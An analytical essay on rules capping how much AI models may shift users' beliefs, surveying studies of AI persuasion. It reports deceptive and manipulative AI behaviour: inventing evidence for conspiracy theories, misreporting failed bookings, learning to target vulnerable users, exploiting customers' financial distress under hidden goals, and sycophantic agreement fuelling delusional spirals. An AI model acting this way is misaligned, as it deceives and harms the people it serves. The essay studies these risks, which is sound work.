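Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect, although the comparisons among the GPT-4 versions could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. A 10-point cap on the net average shift in such conversations would have required the assistant to weaken every evidence-based version in the table, but not the version without evidence. Another version, in which participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, would have narrowly met the cap, with a fall of 9.1 points.

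A per-conversation cap of 10 points would have been much more restrictive, because only participants who started below 60 could have crossed the midpoint, and the average starting belief was above 80. Without a cap, 23% of the believers who had the standard conversation with GPT-5.2 crossed the midpoint.

An average limit over everything an assistant does leaves more room for correction. If conversations about conspiracy theories shift beliefs by 14.6 points and all other conversations shift nothing, the assistant stays within a 10-point average limit as long as no more than about two thirds of its conversations are about conspiracy theories.

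### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

The same technique can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed AI models to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when arguing for it. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects.

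A cap on the average absolute shift could not separate these two uses. A per-conversation cap might even favour the harmful one, because large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory: 16% of those participants moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. GPT-4o used invented evidence to raise this by 50 points, to 99%, and a second conversation that corrected the falsehoods lowered it by 89 points, to 10%.

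An instruction to use only accurate arguments was much more selective than a cap would be. It reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points but left the fall at 11.0. Part of the difference arose because the model, when it had to stay accurate, often failed to argue for the theory and sometimes argued against it. Later models varied widely when the researchers asked them to argue for the theory and permitted invented evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14.0.

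### Counting from what the evidence supports

A defender of caps could reply that the user's prior belief is the wrong baseline, and that an assistant should be free to move her towards what the evidence supports. Such a rule would forbid any conversation that leaves her further from that point. If the evidence supports a probability of 5% for a conspiracy theory, the rule would allow an assistant to lower a user's belief from 55% to 43%, but not to raise it from 55% to 69%.

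In the adviser example, the usage records settle whether the plan suits each user. Under the rule, no user whom the plan does not suit may end above 30%, and no user whom it suits may end below 30%. A message that goes to both kinds of user must therefore leave them at exactly 30%. Any message that raises belief can go only to users whom the plan suits, so it takes them to 100%. The self-interested assistant gets the most acceptances by telling all 300 of them that it does. The other 700 can then infer that the plan does not suit them, and everyone decides correctly.

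This works only if the rule applies to every conversation. Kanwal and Tran's rule requires only that the average error not grow, so the assistant's best unrestricted policy complies with it, even with its 300 wrong recommendations.

Applying the rule requires judging the conclusion as well as each statement. In the experiments, GPT-4o could mislead people with mostly accurate claims. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the conspiracy still raised belief by 10.7 points without safeguards, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 when the model was told to be accurate. A fact-checker could approve nearly every sentence of such a conversation. To detect the problem, someone would have to consider the evidence the AI left out and decide what all the evidence supports.

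That is hardest just after an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the two events by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with conversations about something else. The reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with a written list of the known facts, so the list alone accounted for little of the effect.

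Almost nothing was known at the time about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. The AI used fewer factual arguments than in conversations about older conspiracy theories and more often urged caution. Suppose a user's belief that the shooting was staged falls from 50% to 43% after such a conversation. An auditor who thinks the early evidence supports only "we do not know yet", and records this as 50%, would find a violation. Another auditor, who estimates 5% because staged assassination attempts are rare, would count the same change as an improvement.

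## Uneven effects: what an average hides

The 7-point fall in belief after the attempted assassination of Trump was an average. Belief may have fallen by 7 points in everyone who talked to the AI, or by 70 points in one person in ten and not at all in the others. Only a per-conversation limit could allow the first pattern and rule out the second, so how much the choice of limit matters in practice depends on how much people's responses vary.

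### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

PUPPET, Shen and colleagues' dataset of 1,035 conversations about everyday questions, also shows how widely belief shifts can vary. For example, before and after 5 to 10 exchanges, someone who asked about investing rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the investments are high-risk.

GPT-4o followed one of six sets of instructions, assigned at random. Four sets gave it a secret aim, harmful in two and benign in two. A harmful aim could be to make the user dependent on the chatbot, extract personal data or sell her something. At each turn, these instructions gave the model three manipulation tactics, such as guilt, scarcity and peer pressure, and it could use one or none. The other two sets told it to stay neutral. Three of the six sets also included a profile of the participant's personality, values and life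 goals.

Across all six versions, the absolute shift averaged 15.7 points. The signed shifts had a median near zero and a standard deviation of about 22 points. A repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same results, with an average absolute shift of 15.8 points and a standard deviation of 21.

A standard deviation of 22 points is large. It implies that roughly 8% of participants moved by more than 40 points, whether the shifts follow a bell curve or a more sharply peaked one. The average signed shift was probably about 3 points upwards. (Shen and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.148, which gives 0.148 × 22.4 = 3.3 points if they divided the mean change by its standard deviation.) If so, these conversations would have met a 10-point limit on the signed average but exceeded a 10-point limit on the absolute average. An auditor could not have learned from either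 average how many participants moved by more than 40 points.

The hidden aims clearly affected which way participants' beliefs moved. Participants whose assistant had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise the share who move that way from 40% to 57%. It is less clear how much of the 15.7-point average the hidden aims caused, because that average includes the neutral conversations.

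Some of the spread is also noise. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found a correlation of 0.94 between a control group's opinions before and after. Even with opinions that stable, if the standard deviation of opinions on a 100-point scale is 30, random changes have a standard deviation of about 10. Noise of that size could explain part of PUPPET's spread, but well under half of its variance.

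### What the large political experiments measure

Researchers report the results of the largest experiments on AI persuasion as averages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. They count 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and they put the number of different people at 42,357. Conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by an average of 15.9 points with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt.

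The 9.4-point effect is an average, like any effect measured against a control group. It could come from everyone moving by that amount, or from one person in five moving by 47 points while the rest don't move.

The study contains some evidence that effects differed between participants. Those who disagreed with the position beforehand moved by an average of 15.2 points, and by 26.5 under the most persuasive combinations. If half of all participants disagreed at the start, the other half moved by an average of 3.6 points. Part of this gap arises because someone who starts at 90 on the 100-point agreement scale can rise by at most 10.

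Giving the model information about the participant, such as her age, party and reasons for her opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. People may still respond differently in ways that these details do not capture or that the models could not use. *The AI's Poker Face* similarly found no significant difference in effect by gender or age, but this is weak evidence about the effect on people who are lonely, in debt or unusually trusting.

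Effects also vary substantially between studies, possibly because of differences in topic and degree of interaction, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). An assistant that stays within an average limit on one kind of topic may therefore exceed it on another.

In the later comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations and found that the AI raised agreement by about 14 points, against 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. Although the AI's average effect was about 14 points, 48% of participants who had opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of these opponents would have changed sides through random variation alone.

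The AI's lead over humans was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Only two of 14 personal characteristics clearly changed its size. The lead was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement, and it was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. These results do not establish that the AI affects nearly everyone to a similar degree, because they compare it with human persuaders, and a group that anyone could sway easily would not stand out in that comparison.

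Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants £1 and asked them to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Compared with the canvassers, the AI persuaded about 6 more people in every 100 to give something, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more. Readers could not tell from the average alone that both the number of donors and the size of their donations had changed.

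### Models that single out vulnerable users

In these experiments, the model tried to persuade every user, but a model can also learn to treat a few users differently from the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, approved of being encouraged to do it.

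Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It can get the highest total reward only by telling the two groups apart, because it would lose the approval of the 98% if it encouraged everyone and the approval of the 2% if it advised everyone properly. The minority did not have to be described as gullible, since the model also learned to target them from other cues.

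Standard tests did not reveal the behaviour. After training with the 2% minority, the model scored no worse than before on toxicity or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, helped little. Williams and colleagues had more success by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, but this sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking task, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking. All the users were simulated, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how common such behaviour is in products.

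Newer models can target vulnerable people without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an airline passenger asks an assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without instructions to favour either, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline secretly instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave her lack of money as a reason.

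Jiang and colleagues repeated this test with 15 models and 540 situations. They first recorded which option a model preferred, then told it to promote the other one. To find out whether models targeted vulnerable customers, they compared customers who said money was tight with customers who said it was not an issue. A hidden goal made nine open-source models exploit the customer's statement more often in both groups, but the increase was 10.4 percentage points greater when money was tight. The increase was also 6.7 points greater for customers who felt very anxious than for those who felt calm. The differences were much larger for Gemini-3.6-Flash, at about 22 points for money and 19 for anxiety.

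Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way, but the behaviour is not inevitable. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in about 31% of replies, but was less likely to exploit a customer's money trouble than a customer's statement that money was no problem. Models also exploited customers slightly less when they admitted knowing little than when they claimed some knowledge, so not every weakness increased exploitation. Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, so their percentages do not measure changes in belief.

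*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300 real conversations. Conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality were rarer, at 0.076%, and this risk generally rose with the user's vulnerability. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

An average limit barely registers numbers like these. Suppose an assistant moves each vulnerable user by 60 points:

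| Share of users it targets | Contribution to the average shift |
| --- | --- |
| 2%, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues | 1.2 points |
| 1 in 300 | 0.2 points |
| 0.076% | 0.05 points |

If the assistant moves all other users by 3 points, the average is 4.1 in the first row, where 2% of users are targeted, and close to 3 in the other rows. A 10-point limit on the average would allow every row. A 4-point limit would forbid only the first, and the developer could comply by moving the other users slightly less while still moving the targeted users by 60 points.

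Separate averages for different groups would help only if the groups were defined by what makes users vulnerable. Averages by age or gender could entirely miss an effect on people in distress. To calculate an average for those people, the developer would have to identify them, and an assistant with access to that information could target them more easily.

### The claim of each person

The targeted minority is the main reason to think that an average limit is unfair, however well it works for most people. The argument for a limit in every conversation can be set out in four premises:

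1. Every user has a claim on the developer that its assistant will not manipulate her.
2. Gains to other users do not make up for a breach of that claim.
3. An average limit lets small shifts in other users' beliefs make up for a large shift in hers.
4. A large enough shift is a breach of the claim, or at least a reliable sign of one.

If all four are true, an average limit permits breaches that nothing can make good, and a per-conversation limit does not.

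Shen and colleagues provide support for the first premise by drawing on philosophers who describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities and infringes her autonomy, her capacity to govern herself. On this account, manipulation wrongs a particular person. The second premise applies the familiar objection that utilitarianism lets one person's gain cancel another's loss as if both belonged to the same person. A doctor who deceives one patient cannot defend herself by pointing out that she was honest with the other nine. The third premise is arithmetic, as the example with Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev shows.

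The fourth premise is the weakest. An honest correction can move a user's belief by 60 points, while a manipulative remark can move it by only 2 points and still be enough to make her buy something. Shen and colleagues also scored their conversations with nine automated measures of manipulation, ethics and persuasiveness. Eight had no significant correlation with the size of the belief shift, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A language model produced these scores and may have missed a lot, but they don't support the idea that the size of a shift is a reliable sign of manipulation. Without the fourth premise, the argument supports banning manipulation in every conversation rather than capping belief change.

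Users may also have a claim to be told the truth, which a per-conversation limit violates when it prevents an assistant from correcting a dangerous mistake. In the adviser example, a 30-point cap makes even an honest assistant recommend the plan to 200 users it does not suit. A defender of the cap might argue that the duty not to manipulate is stricter than the duty to inform, but this bad advice is more than a failure to help, because the cap itself causes it.

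Another objection is that users do not know in advance how their conversations will go, so each could choose the average limit for her own sake, without anyone trading her interests against other people's. With an honest assistant and a cap of 10 points, each user in the adviser example has a 77% chance of deciding correctly under the average limit, compared with 70% under the per-conversation limit.

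This reply works if every user has the same chances, as when the assistant picks at random whom to inform, but not if the assistant can tell who is vulnerable. Someone in debt or distress then faces a much higher risk than the average user, and other users' better odds give her no reason to accept it. The evidence of targeting therefore makes the case for individual protection much stronger, although it does not support the fourth premise.

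Gains to others also seem to count sometimes. Few people would defend a rule that stopped one user from being talked into a slightly worse phone plan but prevented thousands from learning that a medicine was unsafe. Shen and colleagues treat manipulation as more or less serious depending on the user's vulnerability, the reversibility of her action and the imbalance of power. She can cancel a phone plan next month, but may not be able to undo the effects of stopping a treatment. This suggests strict protection where the harm is grave, and perhaps a rule elsewhere that limits the largest shifts without forbidding all of them.

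### Limits on the largest shifts

Two kinds of rule lie between the average limit and the per-conversation limit. A *share limit* caps the share of conversations that may shift a user's belief by more than a given amount, for example by allowing at most 3% to exceed 20 points. A *tail limit* caps the mean of the largest shifts, for example by requiring that the top 5% average no more than 25 points. Banks use similar measures for their losses, called value at risk and expected shortfall.

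Consider four assistants, each with 1,000 users:

- The even assistant moves everyone by 8 points.
- The mild targeter moves 40 users by 25 points and the rest by 3.
- The severe targeter moves 20 users by 80 points and the rest by 3.
- The corrector moves 100 users by 40 points, all of them away from a false belief, and the rest by 2.

| | Average shift | Share above 20 points | Mean of the top 5% | Largest shift |
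| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | 10 | 3% | 25 | 20 |
| Even assistant | 8.0 | 0% | 8.0 | 8 |
| Mild targeter | 3.9 | 4% | 20.6 | 25 |
| Severe targeter | 4.5 | 2% | 33.8 | 80 |
| Corrector | 5.8 | 10% | 40.0 | 40 |

For the severe targeter, the top 5% are 50 users, of whom 20 move by 80 points and 30 by 3. Their mean change is (1,600 + 90)/50 = 33.8 points.

All four assistants comply with the average limit, and the even assistant comes closest to breaking it. The share limit rules out the mild targeter but allows the severe one, because it counts large shifts without measuring their size. The tail limit rules out the severe targeter and allows the mild one. Both limits also rule out the corrector, as does the per-conversation limit, so all three still conflict with honest correction.

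The tail limit connects the two original limits. If the tail includes 100% of conversations, its mean is the ordinary average. As the tail shrinks towards the single largest shift, the rule approaches a per-conversation limit. It also fits the theory of average limits. For a tail that contains a share a of conversations, the mean is at most t exactly when there is some number z for which

average of [z + max(|shift| − z, 0)/a] ≤ t.

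With z = 3, the severe targeter's figure is 3 + (0.02 × 77)/0.05 = 33.8, as before. For any fixed z, this is an average limit on a continuous function of the posterior, the kind Babichenko and colleagues study. The share limit is also an average limit, but its function jumps from 0 below the threshold to 1 above it, so it doesn't meet their assumptions.

In the adviser example, suppose each rule uses a threshold of 10 points and, where it needs one, a share of 5%. The self-interested assistant gets 250 acceptances from 1,000 users under the average limit and none under the per-conversation limit. It gets 50 under the share limit, because it can use every permitted exception to win an acceptance. It gets 24 under the tail limit. Those 24 users' beliefs rise by 20 points and the other 976 users' beliefs fall by about half a point each, so the 50 largest changes average just under 10 points.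 If the tail limit is raised to 20 points, acceptances rise to 500, the same number as under a 20-point per-conversation limit.

To protect a small group of users, the share in either rule has to be about as small as the group. If one user in 300 is severely vulnerable and the assistant moves each of these users' beliefs by 60 points, they add 20 points to the mean of the top 1%, but only 4 points to the mean of the top 5%. A share limit of 3% would let the assistant move all of them by any amount.

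The largest measured shifts contain the most noise. If random changes in people's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the largest 5% of changes, in either direction, will average about 23 points even when nobody has tried to persuade them. A 25-point tail limit on measured shifts would leave an honest assistant almost no room to change beliefs, unless the auditor first compared its users' shifts with those of people who had talked about something else.

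## Small shifts that add up

A 10-point cap on each conversation stops the self-interested adviser completely if each user discusses the plan with it only once. But people use the same assistant for months, and the cap resets with every conversation.

### A cap that only slows the adviser down

Suppose the assistant moves a user's belief by 10 points in each conversation, up or down with equal probability, and drops the subject once the belief reaches 0% or 50%. The plan suits 300 of 1,000 users. In the first conversation, the assistant says something favourable about the plan to 200 of those 300 and to 300 of the other 700. The 500 users who hear it now put the probability that the plan suits them at 200/500, or 40%. The plan suits 100 of the remaining 500, so their belief falls to 20%. In the second conversation, the assistant splits the users who are at 40% into two equal groups, and the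 250 in one group reach 50% and accept.

A belief that moves like this follows a *random walk*. A Bayesian user's belief stays the same on average from one conversation to the next, so the final beliefs must still average 30%. Since every user ends at 0% or 50%, 60% of users must accept, the same share as without any limit. The average number of conversations is the number of steps down to 0% times the number of steps up to 50%, here 3 × 2 = 6.

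| Conversations so far | Have accepted, out of 1,000 | Have reached 0% | Still in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 0 | 750 |
| 4 | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| 6 | 453 | 219 | 328 |
| 10 | 537 | 322 | 141 |
| 20 | 592 | 391 | 17 |

A tighter cap slows the process without changing where it ends. With steps of size c, the average number of conversations is (0.3/c) × (0.2/c), so halving the cap quadruples that number. A 5-point cap takes 24 conversations and a 1-point cap takes 600, which is more than a year and a half of daily use.

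An average limit does no better if the auditor counts each conversation separately. Every conversation in the walk shifts belief by 10 points, so the mean meets a 10-point limit. The assistant could also use its best unrestricted policy in one conversation, shifting belief by 24 points on average, and talk to each user twice more about something else, which would bring the mean down to 8.

A 10-point cumulative limit does stop the adviser. A user's belief stays within 10 points of where it began, between 20% and 40%, and she does not accept however often she talks to the assistant. With a 20-point cumulative limit, half the users accept, the same share as with a 20-point cap on a single conversation. For a Bayesian user, a series of conversations has the same effect as one conversation containing all the messages, so the results for a single conversation also apply to cumulative limits.

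A cumulative limit again leaves users of an honest assistant worse off. Under a 10-point cap per conversation, an honest assistant can move every user's belief to 0% or 100% in an average of 3 × 7 = 21 conversations, and all of them decide correctly. Under a 10-point cumulative limit, only 70% decide correctly, the same as without the assistant.

Escudé and Sinander (2019), in *Strategic Research Funding*, study a sender who can release information only gradually. In their main example, a planner funds climate research, and each finding moves the public's belief by a tiny amount. If the planner is patient enough, it provides nearly as much information, and gets nearly the same payoff, as a sender without this restriction. In their model, patience does not affect how much information the sender provides if the public has only two actions and the sender's payoff does not depend on the truth,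 as is the case for the adviser. In *Persuading while Learning*, by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), information comes out gradually because the sender is itself still learning the truth. When the sender's belief follows a random walk and it is impatient enough, its best policy is to reveal everything it knows until the user adopts the product.

The walk requires the user to keep listening. In the model in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), persuasion can fail completely when the sender cannot commit to a policy and the listener can stop at any time. In the adviser example, the user has a good reason to stop, because six conversations leave her exactly as likely to decide correctly as none. If each one took a minute, she would do better to refuse to discuss the plan. In practice, she may keep hearing about it because she uses the assistant for other things.

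### Users who do not follow Bayes' rule

A user who believes whatever the assistant tells her gets there much faster. With a cap of 10 points per conversation, she goes from 30% to 50% in two conversations.

Small shifts can also accumulate under a cap on log-odds, though it takes a little longer. Changes in log-odds add up, so with a cap of 0.1 per conversation, n conversations can move the user's log-odds by up to 0.1n. Moving her from 30% to 50% takes a change of 0.847, so the assistant needs nine conversations, none of which moves her belief by more than about 2.5 percentage points. After 31 conversations she could be 90% sure, and after 55 she could be 99% sure. Differential privacy has the same weakness, because two releases of data with a privacy budget of ε each can change a reader's odds by as much as one release with a budget of 2ε.

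For some users, splitting a message in two makes it more persuasive. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) proves that the timing of information doesn't matter to the sender if the user ends with the same belief whether she processes several messages together or one at a time. Bayes' rule has this property, as do some rules that overreact or underreact to evidence, but base-rate neglect, which gives too little weight to what one already knew, does not.

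Suppose a user replaces her prior odds with their square root before considering any new evidence. Her odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, become 0.65, so even a conversation with no new information raises her belief from 30% to nearly 40%. The assistant can get 76% of such users to accept in a single conversation. If it says nothing of substance in one conversation and uses the next to persuade, it can get 87% to accept.

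Users who hold on to their priors are also easier to move in stages. If a user gives her prior a weight of 80%, proof that the plan suits her raises her belief from 30% to only 44%, but a second piece of proof raises it to 55%.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Shifts can add up even when the assistant has no conclusion in mind. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, set out to explain *delusional spirals*, in which people become confident of outlandish beliefs over long exchanges with a chatbot. Their simulated user starts at 50% on some claim and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds, each of which has four steps:

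1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her belief. If she thinks the claim is 70% likely, she asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply picks one at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
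4. She updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 3/2, which moves her belief by about 10 points at most. But 12 more replies on one side than on the other are enough to move her from 50% to above 99%. A sycophantic chatbot makes such an imbalance likely, because a few replies in favour of a falsehood lead her to assert it more often, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it.

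Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, from no sycophantic replies to all of them, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot, was significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and happened in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, whatever the user had said, did less damage than one that invented evidence to agree with the user.

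They then tested two remedies. The first limited the chatbot to true evidence of its choosing. This reduced the number of spirals, but they still rose with the level of sycophancy, because the chatbot could agree with the user by leaving out evidence. The second warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she had to judge how far to trust it as they talked. Spirals became much rarer, and very sycophantic chatbots did less harm than moderate ones, because users soon noticed the sycophancy. With both remedies, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. Informed users were easier to mislead with selected true evidence than with invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

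"Ideal Bayesians" in the title therefore covers two different kinds of user. The uninformed user reasons correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and Bayes' rule doesn't protect her from that. The informed user has some protection. If her assumptions about the chatbot are right, then of all the times she becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most 1% of the time. So, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers equally likely, she can end up 99% sure of the false answer in at most about 1% of conversations. For a popular product, that is still a lot of people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

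A 10-point cap per message would hardly affect this process. A 10-point cap per conversation would stop it within one conversation, but it could resume the next day from the same point. A 20-point cumulative limit would keep the user's confidence between 30% and 70%, which would prevent the delusion but also keep her from learning the truth from the chatbot.

Caps may even make a delusion harder to leave. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a related mathematical model in which the user's opinion has two stable positions, one of them delusional. Feedback holds her in the delusional position, and outside evidence can bring her back only if it is strong enough to overcome that feedback. If real delusions work like this, a per-conversation cap would prevent the assistant from giving the one strong correction that could help her, even though it would permit the many small confirmations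 that led to the delusion.

### The records of real spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with human readers' labels on a sample of 560.

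The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they ascribed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. One participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into a series of new conversations. A limit that restarts with each conversation would miss this continuity.

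The logs are consistent with gradual accumulation but cannot confirm it. Nobody measured these people's beliefs along the way, so they may have changed in many small steps or a few large ones. Moore and colleagues also chose people who had been harmed, and had no comparison group of unharmed heavy users.

Tests on newer models suggest that the problem persists. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such conversations. In *SPINE* (2026), a language model playing the user challenged other models' answers for up to 25 turns. Every model tested gave in more often as the conversation got longer, so a safety test of two or three turns would miss many failures.

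### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best experiment on whether small shifts add up in ordinary use found very little accumulation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

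Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a conversation like that.

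If each day's use had moved people by one point and the shifts had added up, the total would have been 56 points. Nothing like this happened, for at least two possible reasons. Most people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and so have received few covert arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a message has to reach people before they can accept it, which a survey experiment ensures by design. The effect of the arguments that did reach people may also have worn off.

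There is some evidence on how fast such effects fade. David Rand, a senior author of two studies of AI and voters, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. If an effect fades at a steady rate, repeated pushes level off at the point where each new one only replaces what the user has lost since the last. For a push of 1 point, the ceilings are:

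| How often the push comes | Half remains after a month | A third remains after a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly | 2 points | 1.5 points |
| Weekly | 7 points | 4 points |
| Daily | 44 points | 28 points |

This arithmetic assumes that the tenth attempt at persuasion works as well as the first, but later attempts may have less effect. It does explain how the findings from the eight-week experiment and the chat logs could both be correct. The effect of a monthly argument about economic policy fades before the next one, whereas people in a delusional spiral return to the same subject every day. Some effects also fade much more slowly, such as the reductions in conspiracy beliefs that lasted at least two months.

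For most political topics, a per-conversation limit probably addresses the larger danger, because the single open conversation changed users' beliefs far more than eight weeks of covert argument did. A cumulative limit would matter most for subjects a particular user keeps bringing up.

### Small shifts in many people

Shifts can also add up across people, and a cumulative limit does not help with this. Suppose a million people will vote on a new tax, and each will vote for it if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to do more good than harm. At first, 490,000 would vote for it and 510,000 against. Near the 50% mark, beliefs are evenly spread, with 10,000 voters per percentage point. Then an assistant they all use raises each voter's belief by 2 points.

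| What the assistant does | Votes for | Votes against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 490,000 | 510,000 |
| Raises every belief by 2 points | 510,000 | 490,000 |
| Moves each belief 2 points up or down at random | about 490,000 | about 510,000 |

The 20,000 voters who stood between 48% and 50% change sides, and the tax passes. No conversation comes near a 5-point cap, and the assistant also complies with 5-point average and cumulative limits. The other 98% of voters vote as they would have anyway.

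The random pushes in the last row are just as large, but they mostly cancel. About 10,000 voters switch sides in each direction, and the two groups typically differ by about 100 votes. Pushes matter to the result when they share a direction, and one model answering everybody is an obvious way for that to happen. A thousand newspaper columnists with different biases come closer to the random case.

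The number of users also matters, because the election result changes if the average shift across the whole electorate exceeds 1 point. An assistant used by a third of voters would have to move them by a little over 3 points, which the 5-point cap allows, while one used by 2% of voters would have to move them by more than 50.

This is the case for a *population limit*, a cap on the signed average shift across users on a single question. The harm in the example is the result of the vote, so checking the assistant's effect on each voter separately cannot reveal it. The assistant decided the outcome even though no voter could complain that it had overpowered her. A population limit of just under 1 point would have prevented this. Like any tight cap on the signed average, it would also stop the assistant from correcting a mistake that most voters shared.

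Voters also influence one another, which the example leaves out. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions among 200 agents modelled on Reddit users, then added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority. Over 50 rounds, the share opposed to capitalism rose by 33 percentage points and the share opposed to abortion by 12.5, while opposition to feminism hardly changed. The effect mostly disappeared when the 80 agents left after 10 rounds, but lasted when they left after 30. The simulated Reddit users were also language models, so the percentages may not carry over to people. The simulation still illustrates how posts that each look normal can together steer a group.

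### Whether rival assistants cancel out

One objection is that nobody gets all their information from one assistant. Rival products, newspapers, campaigns and friends push in different directions, and the small pushes may offset one another, as in the random case. Suppose five assistants each serve a fifth of the voters, and three raise support for the tax by 2 points while two lower it by 2 points. The tax gains 12,000 votes, loses 8,000 and still fails. False beliefs can also be undone later. When Costello and colleagues followed an AI's arguments for a conspiracy theory with a correction, the correction reversed the effect.

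Besides cancelling errors, competition can keep an assistant from winning more acceptances than the truth would. The phone company's assistant might have a rival, which a competitor pays whenever a user rejects the plan. If users consult both, the first assistant can guarantee 30% acceptance by telling the truth, and the rival can guarantee 70% rejection the same way. These add up to 100%, so neither can do better than its guarantee, and acceptance falls from 60% to 30%.

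Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a more general result for conversations with several AI systems that have different goals. If some weighted mixture of those goals comes close to the user's goals, competition between the systems can serve the user about as well as a single assistant that shares her goals perfectly. Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model's goals combine good outcomes for patients with a bias towards its sponsor's drug, and these biases cancel in the mixture. They also found that a mixture of language models' answers to opinion surveys matched people's answers better than any single model's answers did.

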